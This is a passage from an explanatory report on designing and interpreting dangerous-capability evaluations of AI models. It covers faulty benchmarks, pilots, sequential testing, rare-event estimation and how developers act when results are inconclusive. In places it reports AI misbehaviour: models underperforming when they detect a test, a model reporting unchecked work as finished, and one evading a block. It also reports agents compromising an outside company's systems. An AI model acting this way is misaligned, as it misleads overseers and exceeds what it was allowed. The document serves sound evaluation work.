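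Scores that depend on human judgement can also change between rounds of testing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons according to its own system card, but on 18 according to the card for Claude Opus 4. In the planning trial, Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 1.53 times after Deloitte updated its rubric, while the threshold stayed at 2.8 times. If the old rubric had raised Claude Opus 4's score of 2.53 in the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5, which is over the threshold. Evaluators who change how they mark a test should therefore check whether the old threshold still makes sense.

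### Tasks that reject correct work

A faulty task lowers every model's score, including that of a model with the capability. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, became the best-known example in 2026. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems, chosen because models often failed them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that at least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

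This matters for dangerous-capability evaluations because Anthropic used 42 of the harder problems, with a 50% threshold, to test whether models could do several hours of software work. OpenAI's figure doesn't apply directly to those 42, but if the same share of them were faulty, about 17 sound problems would remain. A model that solved all 17 and nothing else would score 40%, below the threshold, however capable it was. Claude Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of the 42 problems.

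Each of these problems comes with a reference solution that should pass its tests. If it passes, it proves that an acceptable answer exists, but not that the tests accept other equally good answers. To check that, someone who hasn't seen the reference has to solve the problem.

Leaked answers cause the opposite error. In a set of computational biology tasks for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that models could score very highly on some by searching the literature or recalling what they had learned in training. The concern was original work on pathogens, so those scores overstated the relevant ability. Models stayed clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of the six tasks, so leaked answers could not have caused a false alarm on those.

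A stricter threshold leaves less room for faults in the test. METR doesn't report a time horizon at 99% reliability, partly because the result would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. If 2% of the tasks reject every answer, no model can reach 99%.

### Controls, pilots and a dry run

The most direct way to check that a threshold is reachable is to run the test on a positive control, a model or person known to have the capability. For each family of its AI research evaluations, Anthropic used an expert's reference solution to guarantee that the tasks were solvable and to decide what counts as a high score. It also made easier versions of its own tasks to see progress before any model solved the hardest ones. Gekker and colleagues similarly recommend testing at the critical level of difficulty and within a margin of it.

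A reference solution checks the grader, but it doesn't show that the task can be finished under the model's conditions. Its writer may have had more time, different tools or knowledge of where the weakness is. Evaluators therefore also need a pilot in which skilled people start from the same instructions as the model. For most of its tasks, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Their successful attempts provide the human times for the curve and show that an outsider can finish the task.

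A control that should fail is worth adding, such as a program that does nothing or copies its input. Such a program takes minutes to write, and it would have exposed the 67% starting score on the duplicate-lines task and caught the task in which a system got a nearly perfect score by deleting the file.

An older model is useful for a dry run because the evaluators already know roughly what it can do. If a model they consider safe crosses the threshold, the test is saturated or the threshold is too low. The dry run also finds technical faults before they use up time with the new model. METR tries each new model on a small development set first, then launches six runs on every task in its main set. Those runs, about 1,000 in total, should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks because software breaks and tasks need repair.

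Finally, evaluators can simulate results before running the test. They assume a true success rate, calculate how often a model with that rate would receive each verdict, and repeat this for several rates. If a model they would consider dangerous rarely reaches the threshold, they need to change the threshold, the tasks or the sample.

Kaur notes that models can underperform when they detect a test. That would weaken all of these checks, because they show that a capable participant could reach the threshold, but not that the new model is trying to.

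### The invented company's pilot

With 56 networks, the invented company can reliably tell a 20% success rate only from 40% or more. Its managers consider raising the line of concern from 30% to 40% to match. First they pay 20 professionals to attempt one network each for a working day. At $100 an hour this costs $16,000, about as much as six tasks, though attempts on networks that need no changes can count towards the human baselines. (All the figures here are invented.)

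Only seven of the 20 professionals (35%) copy the planted file. The company can't yet tell whether a 40% threshold is higher than skilled people can reach, because seven successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 59%, and it doesn't know why the other 13 failed. To find out, the engineers go through the logs and run their own reference solution on each of the 13 networks.

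| Cause | How the engineers recognise it | Failures | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The person was still making progress at the end of the day | 5 | Let the same person continue |
| Faulty network | The reference solution fails too | 4 | Repair it and bring in someone new |
| Difficulty | The reference solution works, but the person was stuck for hours | 4 | Keep the network and build an easier version |

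With another half day, three of the five who ran out of time succeed. Three of the four newcomers, who don't already know the layout, also succeed on the repaired networks. The total rises to 13 of 20, or 65%, well above the proposed line. However, networks that take a professional a day and a half are harder than the company intended, so the engineers should check that 50 million tokens are still enough for these networks.

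Of the three causes, only the faulty networks are certain to stop a model too. A model isn't limited by the working day, and it may find a route that the professionals missed. Four of the 20 networks were broken, so the highest possible score was 80% and the 40% threshold could be reached.

The managers should still reject that line. The company estimates that security staff would stop two-thirds of the intrusions that succeed on the simulated networks. A model with a true success rate of 35% on those networks would therefore succeed in about 12% of real attempts, above the capability threshold of 10%. Such a model would cross a line of 40%, or 23 successes out of 56, only 21% of the time, compared with 81% of the time for a line of 30%.

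The faults are a more serious problem, because the remaining networks probably contain them at a similar rate. The engineers simulate the whole evaluation twice, once with all networks working and once with a one-in-five chance that each network is broken. As before, up to 11 successes are acceptable and 17 or more are cause for concern.

| True success rate on sound networks | Acceptable, no faults | Concern, no faults | Acceptable, a fifth faulty | Concern, a fifth faulty |
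|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | under 1% | over 99% | under 1% |
| 20% | 55% | 4% | 82% | 1% |
| 30% | 6% | 53% | 28% | 17% |
| 40% | under 1% | 95% | 3% | 65% |

Unnoticed faults would raise the chance of clearing a model at the line of concern from 6% to 28%. The company could lower both lines by a fifth to compensate, but it has seen only four faults, so it can't precisely estimate what share of the networks are faulty. A better option is to run the reference solution on all 56 networks, which costs almost nothing, and repair the ones that fail. If 11 can't be repaired, the company should drop them and use the other 45.

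## Getting more evidence from the same budget

About 90% of the invented company's planned spending goes on professionals who attempt the same networks as the model. They don't have to attempt every one. If they attempt one network in four, the average cost falls to

$250 + $2,400 ÷ 4 = $850 per task,

and $150,000 buys 176 tasks instead of 56 (all invented figures). By the earlier sample-size calculation, the company can then tell a 20% success rate from about 31%, where before it needed 40%. A model with a true rate of 30% would look acceptable about 0.2% of the time, compared with 6% under the old plan.

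The company loses its check on the difficulty of the other 132 networks. It intended each network to take a professional about a working day, and must now infer whether they do from a sample of 44, which it should draw at random. If ten of the 44 prove too hard, the share of the whole set that is too hard could be anywhere from about 12% to 38%. The company also misses faults that professionals would have noticed but a reference solution would not reveal. As a compromise, it could pay one professional per network instead of three. This costs $1,050 per task and buys 142 tasks, enough to distinguish 20% from about 32%. Every network then gets a human attempt, though one person's time is a poor measure of a network's difficulty.

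Building 120 more networks would cost $288,000, almost twice the evaluation budget, because each takes three days of an engineer's time. The engineers could generate variants of existing networks by script, but similar networks count as fewer independent trials.

The baselines don't depend on the model, so the company can reuse them when it repeats the evaluation in six months. Testing on the original 56 networks will then cost only $14,000 in tokens, provided the networks have stayed out of the training data.

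### Cheap tests first

In staged testing, every version of a model takes a cheap test, and only those that cross a low threshold go on to the costly one. A developer that instead gives every version its most expensive evaluation spends much of the money on models far below any dangerous-capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's sequence of bottleneck tests followed by attack simulations is one example of staged testing. METR's template safety framework for developers who are not yet at the frontier starts with a general capability threshold, continues with "pre-hazard" thresholds and ends with thresholds for the hazardous capabilities themselves.

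Suppose, using invented figures, that a screening test costs $5,000 and the full evaluation costs $150,000. A company that screens six versions a year and fully evaluates only the two that cross the screening threshold spends $330,000. Fully evaluating all six would cost $900,000.

The drawback is that a dangerous model goes undetected if either stage misses it. If the screen catches 90% of dangerous models and the full evaluation catches 95% of those that reach it, together they catch only 85.5%. To catch 90% overall with the same full evaluation, the screen has to catch about 95%. Evaluators should therefore set the screen's threshold low and accept many false alarms.

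How low to set the screening threshold depends on how well the screening test predicts the full test. If models that score 30% on quick hacking puzzles have scored anywhere from 5% to 40% on full networks, nearly every model will still need the full test, and screening saves little. The relationship between the two scores can also shift without warning, for example when a developer trains a new model specifically for long tasks.

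The same idea works for single prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes testing every prompt a few times, then using the rest of a fixed budget to sample the still-unresolved prompts more times.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Evaluators can also save attempts within one test by checking the results as they arrive. The classic method uses a running likelihood ratio, which compares how well two success rates explain the results so far. The ratio starts at 1. For the company's rates of 20% and 30%, each success multiplies it by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and each failure by 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. The company stops and reports concern if the ratio reaches 20, or an acceptable result if it falls to 1/20.

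These limits keep each kind of error at or below 5%, however often the company checks the results. The test would end if the first eight tasks were all successes or the first 23 were all failures. If the true rate is 20% or 30%, the test takes roughly 100 to 110 tasks on average, about half the 200 that a fixed design requires. If the true rate is near 25%, the average is about 180 and some runs go well beyond 200, so the company needs to set a maximum number of tasks and a rule for what happens when a test reaches it.

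Repeating an ordinary significance test as results come in raises the risk of a false alarm. Someone who applies a 5% test after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% risk. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets a suitably strict standard for evaluators who choose their next test as they go. For every unsafe model, the probability that the procedure ever certifies it as safe must stay below a stated limit. An evaluator who changes the stopping rule or the acceptance rule after seeing results has to recalculate the error rate for the new procedure.

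If the test can stop early, the company has to attempt the networks in random order, because a run of easy ones at the start could end it too soon. The score when the test stops is exaggerated (after eight straight successes it is 100%), so the company should report the verdict and treat the percentage with caution. Stopping early also saves only money the company hasn't yet spent. If it has already paid for the human baselines, each skipped task saves $250 of its $850 cost. The company could run the model first and pay professionals afterwards, but an outside team with two weeks of access would rather have the baselines ready.

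### Choosing the most informative tasks

A task that a model is almost certain to solve, or almost certain to fail, reveals little about its ability. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, gives this a number. In a common version, the probability of solving a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the task separates weak models from strong ones. The information from one attempt is *a*² × P × (1 − P), which is highest when P is one half. A task that the model solves 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much, so evaluators would need five such tasks to replace one well-chosen one.

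For a pass/fail decision, the best tasks are those that a model exactly at the threshold would solve half the time. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) similarly suggests concentrating on tasks whose demands are near the limit of an agent's ability.

This requires knowing the difficulties beforehand, so the company would have to run several older models on all its networks to estimate them. It would also have to recalculate its thresholds, since succeeding on 30% of specially chosen networks is not equivalent to succeeding on 30% of ordinary ones. The method further assumes that a model which solves hard tasks will usually solve easier ones. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* describes an exception, an agent that succeeded 70% of the time at finding rewards in a simulated environment. Its failures ran diagonally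 across the grid of tasks and did not cluster among the hardest, so an evaluator who skipped the easy tasks would have misjudged it.

Optimal design generalises the idea by choosing in advance the measurements that will most reduce the uncertainty of the final estimate. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate the highest benchmark scores that models can reach with a given amount of training computation. The paper's algorithm recovered nearly the same curves as the full data with about 20% of the evaluation budget, and with 5% on two of the six benchmarks.

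That saving came from evaluating fewer models, though, and the selected models were still run on the whole test. The approach would help a developer forecast when the next generation might reach a threshold, but it doesn't mean the invented company can test its one model on a fifth of the networks.

### A few expert grades and many cheap ones

Expert graders are expensive when answers are long and technical, as in a plan for making a virus. An AI judge is cheap but may be biased. Evaluators can combine them by having the judge grade everything and experts grade a random sample. In its simplest form, the estimate is

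expert average on the sample − β × (judge's average on the sample − judge's average on everything),

where β reflects how closely the judge's scores follow the experts'. Suppose experts give a sample of 80 answers an average of 30%, while the judge gives the same 80 an average of 42% and all 400 answers an average of 38%. The sample was evidently a little better than the rest. With β at 0.8, the estimate is 30 − 0.8 × 4 = 26.8% (invented figures). The judge's generosity doesn't matter, because it raises both of the judge's averages equally and cancels out.

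Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, apply this correction separately to each group of questions, such as each level of difficulty. If experts grade a share π of the answers and the judge's scores explain a share R² of the variation in the expert grades, the gain in efficiency is

1 / (1 − (1 − π) × R²).

When experts grade a fifth of the answers, an R² of 0.9 provides as much evidence as having 3.6 times as many expert grades. With an R² of 0.1, the multiple is only 1.09. On eight public benchmarks, the researchers measured gains of 2.73 to 11.03 times.

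The cheap judge that McFadyen and colleagues tested would work well here. It rejected 12% of correct answers, but its verdicts explained about 87% of the variation in correctness as judged by stronger models. Regrading a random fifth of the answers would remove its bias, and each regraded answer would provide as much evidence as about 3.3 would without the cheap judge's verdicts.

The correction fails if the experts grade only the answers that the judge flagged, because those aren't a random sample. It may also help little on dangerous biology, where a judge that can recognise a correct algebra answer might still miss the one wrong step that ruins a protocol. The invented company doesn't need the correction because its software already checks for the planted file at no cost.

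### Estimating success from parts of a task

When a model almost never completes a task, full attempts provide little evidence because nearly all of them score zero. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed two ways to address this problem.

In the milestone method, evaluators divide the task into stages and start the model at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones. They then multiply the stages' success rates, as Murray and colleagues do with the steps of a cyberattack.

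If a model has a 30% chance of passing each of four stages, it completes the whole task 0.8% of the time, or about once in 123 full attempts. Ten attempts at each stage would produce about three successes per stage, so evaluators could multiply the four success rates to estimate the full-task rate from 40 short runs.

In the second method, expert best-of-N, the model proposes several continuations at every step, software ranks them by the probability the model assigns them, and an expert picks the first that looks useful. If the expert picks number *i* on the list, the method multiplies the estimated chance of unaided success by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)).

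*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete, to compare the estimates with real success rates. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and most of the runs used GPT-4o. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times.

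Milestones worked well when a full run counted as a success only if the model reached every milestone in the set order. The true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for only one of the ten tasks. When any correct final answer counted, it fell outside for seven, and the method's estimates were consistently too low. The models had found routes to the answer that the milestones left out. The researchers had picked tasks with a natural order, which favoured the method, so the error could well be larger for a cyberattack that can proceed in many ways.

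Expert best-of-N did worse, underestimating the success rate on every task and giving estimates that had little relation to the true rates. The formula explains much of this, because even a first-choice continuation halves the estimate. A model that would complete a ten-step task every time without help gets an estimate of at most (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. The method can still show evaluators a dangerous sequence of actions they would otherwise never see, but they shouldn't use its estimates.

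Both methods tend to make a model look safer than it is, so a high milestone estimate is good reason for concern. A low estimate is reassuring only if there is also an argument that no other route exists.

### How many attempts a clean record covers

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues found a further difficulty in October 2026. In one of the DeepMind tasks, two Gemini models failed all ten unaided runs at each of the four milestones. Phuong and colleagues estimated the chance of completing the task in one trial at below one in 2,700. But an attacker can keep trying, and the total risk then depends on what the attacker loses by failing.

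If the success rate at each of *k* milestones is a small *p*, the chance of finishing within *B* attempts is approximately

Suppose a model must reach *k* milestones in order and has a budget of *B* attempts, each of which succeeds with probability *p*. When *B* is large and *B* × *p* is small, its chance of reaching all of them is approximately *B* × *p*^*k* if every failure sends it back to the start, and (*B* × *p*)^*k* / *k*! if it keeps every milestone it has reached.

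An attempt here means one try at one milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts the 40 failures could cover if the total risk had to stay below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. With a full reset, a written proof shows that the failures cover at least 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof raises this to 185. With progress kept, they cover only ten. The results differ because 40 failures are still compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, four successes in a row are very unlikely, but the probability of four successes anywhere in eleven attempts is already above 1%.

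Cyberattacks often resemble the second case, because an intruder who has stolen a password usually still has it after failing to break into the next machine. A company that used the more generous figure would overstate its test's coverage by a factor of about 18.

The calculation also shows how to allocate test runs. When an attacker can save progress at some points but not others, the long stretches without a save point are the hardest to complete. If successes are rare and there are many attempts, the most efficient plan is to divide nearly all the runs equally among the milestones in those stretches.

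All of this assumes that the prepared starting points resemble the situations a model would reach by itself, that the model can't skip a milestone, and that success at one milestone is independent of success at the next. The last assumption can easily fail. Suppose one campaign in ten uses a prompt with which everything works, and the other nine use prompts with which nothing does. The chance of passing two milestones is then 10%, but multiplying their separate 10% rates gives 1%. The test itself can't show whether the successes are independent.

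### Sampling and extrapolating rare answers

Højmark and colleagues recommended using methods from rare-event statistics, and researchers have since applied such methods to harmful text. In importance sampling, evaluators draw answers from a substitute model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the substitute's. If the substitute gives an answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each appearance gets a weight of 0.001.

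Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made such substitutes by adjusting the internal activity of five small open-weight models. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and it could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Such small probabilities matter when a request can be repeated many times. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

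The substitute model must be able to produce every kind of harmful answer that the original can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the substitute rarely produces some of these answers, their weights become enormous and the estimate can collapse. The method also requires each answer's exact probability under both models, which an outside evaluator may not be able to get.

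In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without the substitute, and periodically shift the budget towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Højmark and colleagues had suggested this technique, among others. Liu and colleagues tested it on safety-related text tasks, so its value for long agent tasks has not yet been shown.

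These methods measure the risk from a given prompt. A developer may also want to know how bad the worst prompt will be among many more than it can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each test prompt the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, take the ten highest probabilities and extrapolate from them. If Q(*n*) is the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, they assume that for large *n*

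−ln Q(*n*) = C × *n*^(−*c*),

and fit the constants C and *c* to those ten prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.03% and the worst in 1,000 has 0.25% (invented figures). The formula then predicts about 1.2% for the worst in 10,000 and 3.8% for the worst in 100,000.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst prompt among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. But the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. All the prompts also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail.

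Measuring the probabilities takes many answers per prompt. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. When they counted any answer with the key information, they needed at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. Angell and colleagues later reduced the number of answers needed by using importance sampling, and found that their estimates could also predict the risk from unseen prompts. The invented company still couldn't use the method, because 100 attempts at each of 100 agent tasks would cost $500,000 at $50 an attempt.

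Forecasts can also guide spending. Jones and colleagues used theirs to predict whether a cheap model writing many attack prompts would find a more effective one than an expensive model writing few. The forecast was right 63% of the time overall, and 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

### One good campaign or thousands of prompts

More trials are only one way to get more evidence. Kaur argues that a procedure which separates dangerous models from safe ones sharply can replace a very large number of weak trials. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the procedure draws out the harm from an unsafe model and *q*₀ the probability that it does so from a safe one. If it finds nothing, the evidence for safety, in bits, is

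log₂[(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)],

where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. At the made-up rates from Kaur's earlier example, 0.9 and 0.1, a clean red-teaming campaign provides log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. A fixed set of prompts that tries to tell a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000 would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much. The company, which wants the odds to fall to 0.08 of their starting value, would need two clean campaigns.

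A method that needs fewer trials can still cost more. At invented prices, three specialists working for three days at $100 an hour cost $7,200, while 4,400 short prompts at two cents each cost $88. The comparison reverses for agent attempts at $50 each, since 4,400 of them cost $220,000. It also reverses when the harm is rare enough. At a rate of one in 100,000, matching a single campaign would take about 440,000 prompts, which would cost $8,800, and writing that many independent prompts would be harder than paying for the answers.

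To measure the real rates, evaluators need a positive control to estimate *q*₁ and a model they are confident is safe to estimate *q*₀. Suppose specialists run ten campaigns on each and find the harm nine times in the positive control and once in the safe model. The 95% intervals are about 55% to 99.7% for *q*₁ and 0.3% to 45% for *q*₀. If *q*₁ is at the bottom of its interval and *q*₀ is at the top, a clean campaign reduces the odds by a factor of only about 1.25, and the company would need twelve clean campaigns instead of two.

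At the same invented wage, those 20 calibration campaigns would cost $144,000, nearly the company's entire budget. A large developer could spread the cost over many models, as long as the procedure works equally well on each new one. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build reference models with known capabilities, but almost none report how often their procedures succeed on those models.

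## What evaluators do when the test cannot settle the question

In the invented example, the company's model copied the planted file on 16 of the 56 networks at the first attempt, a score of 29%. Before the test, the company decided that 11 or fewer successes would be acceptable and 17 or more would be cause for concern, so the result is in the middle zone, one success short of the upper threshold. The 95% interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 17% to 42%, which includes both the 20% the company can accept and the 40% it designed the test to detect. If the four further attempts at each network average the same score, the interval narrows only to about 19% to 38%.

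Prior beliefs don't settle the question, because the updated probability depends on the true success rate assumed for a dangerous model. The company began with a 20% probability that the model was dangerous. If a dangerous model has a true rate of 30%, 16 successes are 3.1 times as likely from it as from an acceptable model with a true rate of 20%, and the probability rises to 44%. If the dangerous rate is 40% instead, the same result slightly favours the acceptable model, and the probability falls to 14%.

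When a test cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, evaluators can treat the threshold as crossed, claim only what the test showed, look for other evidence, wait for a better test, or change the criterion. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried most of these options since 2025, often several for the same model.

### Treating the threshold as crossed

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if nobody had established that the model needed them. The company wanted the protections ready before they were required, and expected to need practice in running them. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tasks, and Anthropic released it under AI Safety Level 3 in May 2025 while still assessing whether the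 level applied.

Under Anthropic's policy before 2026, an inconclusive test counted against the model, because Anthropic could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the model needed the Level 3 safeguards and a follow-up assessment to confirm that it needed nothing stricter. A participant in the forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the evaluation report under the 2024 version as an affirmative case that the model does not cross a threshold.

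Some of the safeguards limit what users can obtain. Separate AI models scan conversations as they happen and block a narrow class of information, at first only information about biological weapons. Anthropic also reviews traffic afterwards, pays people who report ways around the filters, and exempts vetted organisations that need the blocked material for legitimate research. The other safeguards protect the model's files from theft, for instance by restricting how much data can leave the network. Anthropic warned that the filters would block some legitimate requests and require a moderate amount of extra computing. It reserved the right to switch the safeguards off if further testing cleared the model.

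They became normal practice instead. By June 2026, Anthropic was treating a strong new model as having the relevant capability "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", according to the system card for Claude Mythos 5. When it released Claude Opus 4, the company had not announced that the model definitely crossed the threshold, and with the safeguards already running, it had less reason to find out.

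OpenAI has used its ratings similarly. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, it announced stronger safeguards and more testing. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It applied that rating as a precaution.

The invented company should also apply safeguards, even though it doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. If the danger begins at 30%, safeguards are the better choice on average when a miss is more than 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If it begins at 40%, a miss has to be more than six times as bad. The company had judged a miss to be 50 times as bad, which is above both figures.

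### From "cannot rule out" to a verdict

OpenAI's next precaution became a firm conclusion within 25 days. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

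OpenAI acted before the final verdict. It tightened access to Astra, paused internal work that didn't meet the new security requirements, and set up monitors that read the model's reasoning and can interrupt risky actions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 18, still called the evidence preliminary.

A different kind of test settled the matter. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that some of the material had been in Astra's training data. OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than the previous model and used two undisclosed flaws. Specialists then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system,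 and it turned unknown flaws in both into working attacks.

These successes are much stronger evidence than a perfect benchmark score, because Astra could not have memorised attacks on unknown flaws. A working attack also shows that the model has the ability, so evaluators don't need to measure a success rate. But the definition requires such attacks on "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's public account describes only a few targets. The company still had to judge that success on these would extend to others.

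If evaluators wrongly judge a model to be dangerous, the resulting safeguards can interrupt many harmless tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards may mistakenly stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but flagged tasks run through OpenAI's API stop.

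### Claiming only what the test showed

An evaluation that can't settle whether a model crosses a threshold can still establish an upper limit on the model's capability. Anthropic used this approach for Claude Sonnet 5, which scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research ability. Anthropic had already concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, so it concluded that Sonnet 5 didn't either.

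This comparison saves a developer from running its most expensive evaluations on every weaker model. But if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, it can't show that Sonnet 5 is below the threshold. The method also can't be used on the most capable models, which matter most. Anthropic had no stronger model to compare Mythos 5 with, so it had to examine the threshold directly.

The invented company could claim, with 95% confidence, that its model's true success rate on networks like these is below about 40%. If security staff would stop two-thirds of the intrusions that would otherwise succeed, the success rate in real attempts would be below about 13%, and the added risk would be up to 1.3 percentage points a year. The limit was 1 point, so the claim is true but does not show that the model's risk is within the limit. Shortening the claim to "the model did not reach the upper line" would be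 misleading.

A bound is more useful when the company can adjust its decision to fit it. For example, the company might release the model only to customers for whom a 13% success rate would be tolerable, such as security firms that test their own networks. It would then rely on access controls to keep the model away from everyone else.

### Looking for other evidence

When benchmark scores no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, developers can study how a model performs in ordinary work. For Mythos 5, Anthropic no longer based its verdict on its automated AI research tests, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. It had to decide whether the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whether automation had dramatically accelerated AI progress.

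For the first part, Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model, using Claude to search the records for clear problems and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make.

| Type of problem | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Stated an unchecked guess as a fact | 41 |
| Reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't | 16 |
| Tried to get around a block | 9 |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 |
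| Invented important details | 3 |

In one session, the model monitoring a software release reported that everything was healthy, but it had checked for only one type of error. After people noticed the failure, the model underestimated the number of errors by a factor of 20. A research group could hardly leave such a system unsupervised, and a short benchmark might never reveal this weakness.

The counts are harder to interpret than the examples. The first problem appears in 4.6% of sessions, but Anthropic gives no comparable rate for its engineers, who presumably also make unchecked claims. It also doesn't say how low the rate would have to be for the model to count as a substitute. The records are good evidence that the model has particular faults, but weaker evidence of how far it is from the threshold.

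For the second part, Anthropic looked at the pace of progress. Mythos 5 was above the long-term trend by about as much as its predecessor, which Anthropic took as evidence against further acceleration. Anthropic said its unpublished internal measures also showed no sustained doubling caused by AI. METR did separate testing and reached a consistent conclusion.

Several kinds of evidence can be persuasive together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the invented company asks security specialists to read its model's logs, and each specialist would judge a safe model harmless 95% of the time and a dangerous one harmless 40% of the time. Each favourable opinion reduces the odds of danger by a factor of about 2.4. To lower the probability of danger from 44% to its 2% cut-off, the company must reduce the odds by a factor of about 39, which takes five favourable opinions if they are independent.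 But the specialists all read the same logs, so if the model failed because of a poor prompt, all five could make the same mistake. Their agreement would then be little stronger as evidence than one opinion.

Anthropic's staff surveys also have this weakness, because employees use the same tools and talk to each other. Surveying more employees reduces the influence of one unusual opinion but doesn't remove an error they share.

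### Waiting for a better test

The invented company could postpone its decision until it has 200 networks, enough to tell 20% from 30%. The 144 additional networks would cost $2,400 each to build and $250 each to test, or $381,600, not counting any human baselines. Four engineers would need 108 working days, about five months, to build them. The company had planned to repeat the evaluation after six months because by then better tools would have made the old result unreliable.

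Biology has the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic kept releasing models while the Boston laboratory trial it co-sponsored was under way, and newer models were already out when the results appeared. Anthropic considered those results ambiguous. A developer that waited for such a trial before each release would fall behind competitors that didn't.

Delaying a release also doesn't remove the danger inside the company. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back some larger runs for longer. It also delayed parts of Astra's release to strengthen the safeguards, which gave it time to collect more evidence. Such a delay is most useful when, as in this case, a decisive test takes weeks and the company restricts its own use of the model while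 it waits.

### Changing the criterion

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0. It explained that its capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but evaluation science could not show whether they had crossed them.

Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and used biology as its example. Its models did well on most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to make a strong case that it was high. Anthropic had taken precautions, but these did little to persuade others. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and competitors to act, and "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for doing so.

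The ambiguity was only one reason for the rewrite. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and said a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards at higher levels. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

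Anthropic instead separated what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The capability thresholds now appear in a table of its industry-wide recommendations, and Anthropic has kept this structure in a later version. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and regular reports on the overall risk from its models. In April, it clarified the definition of its AI research threshold after readers pointed out unclear wording.

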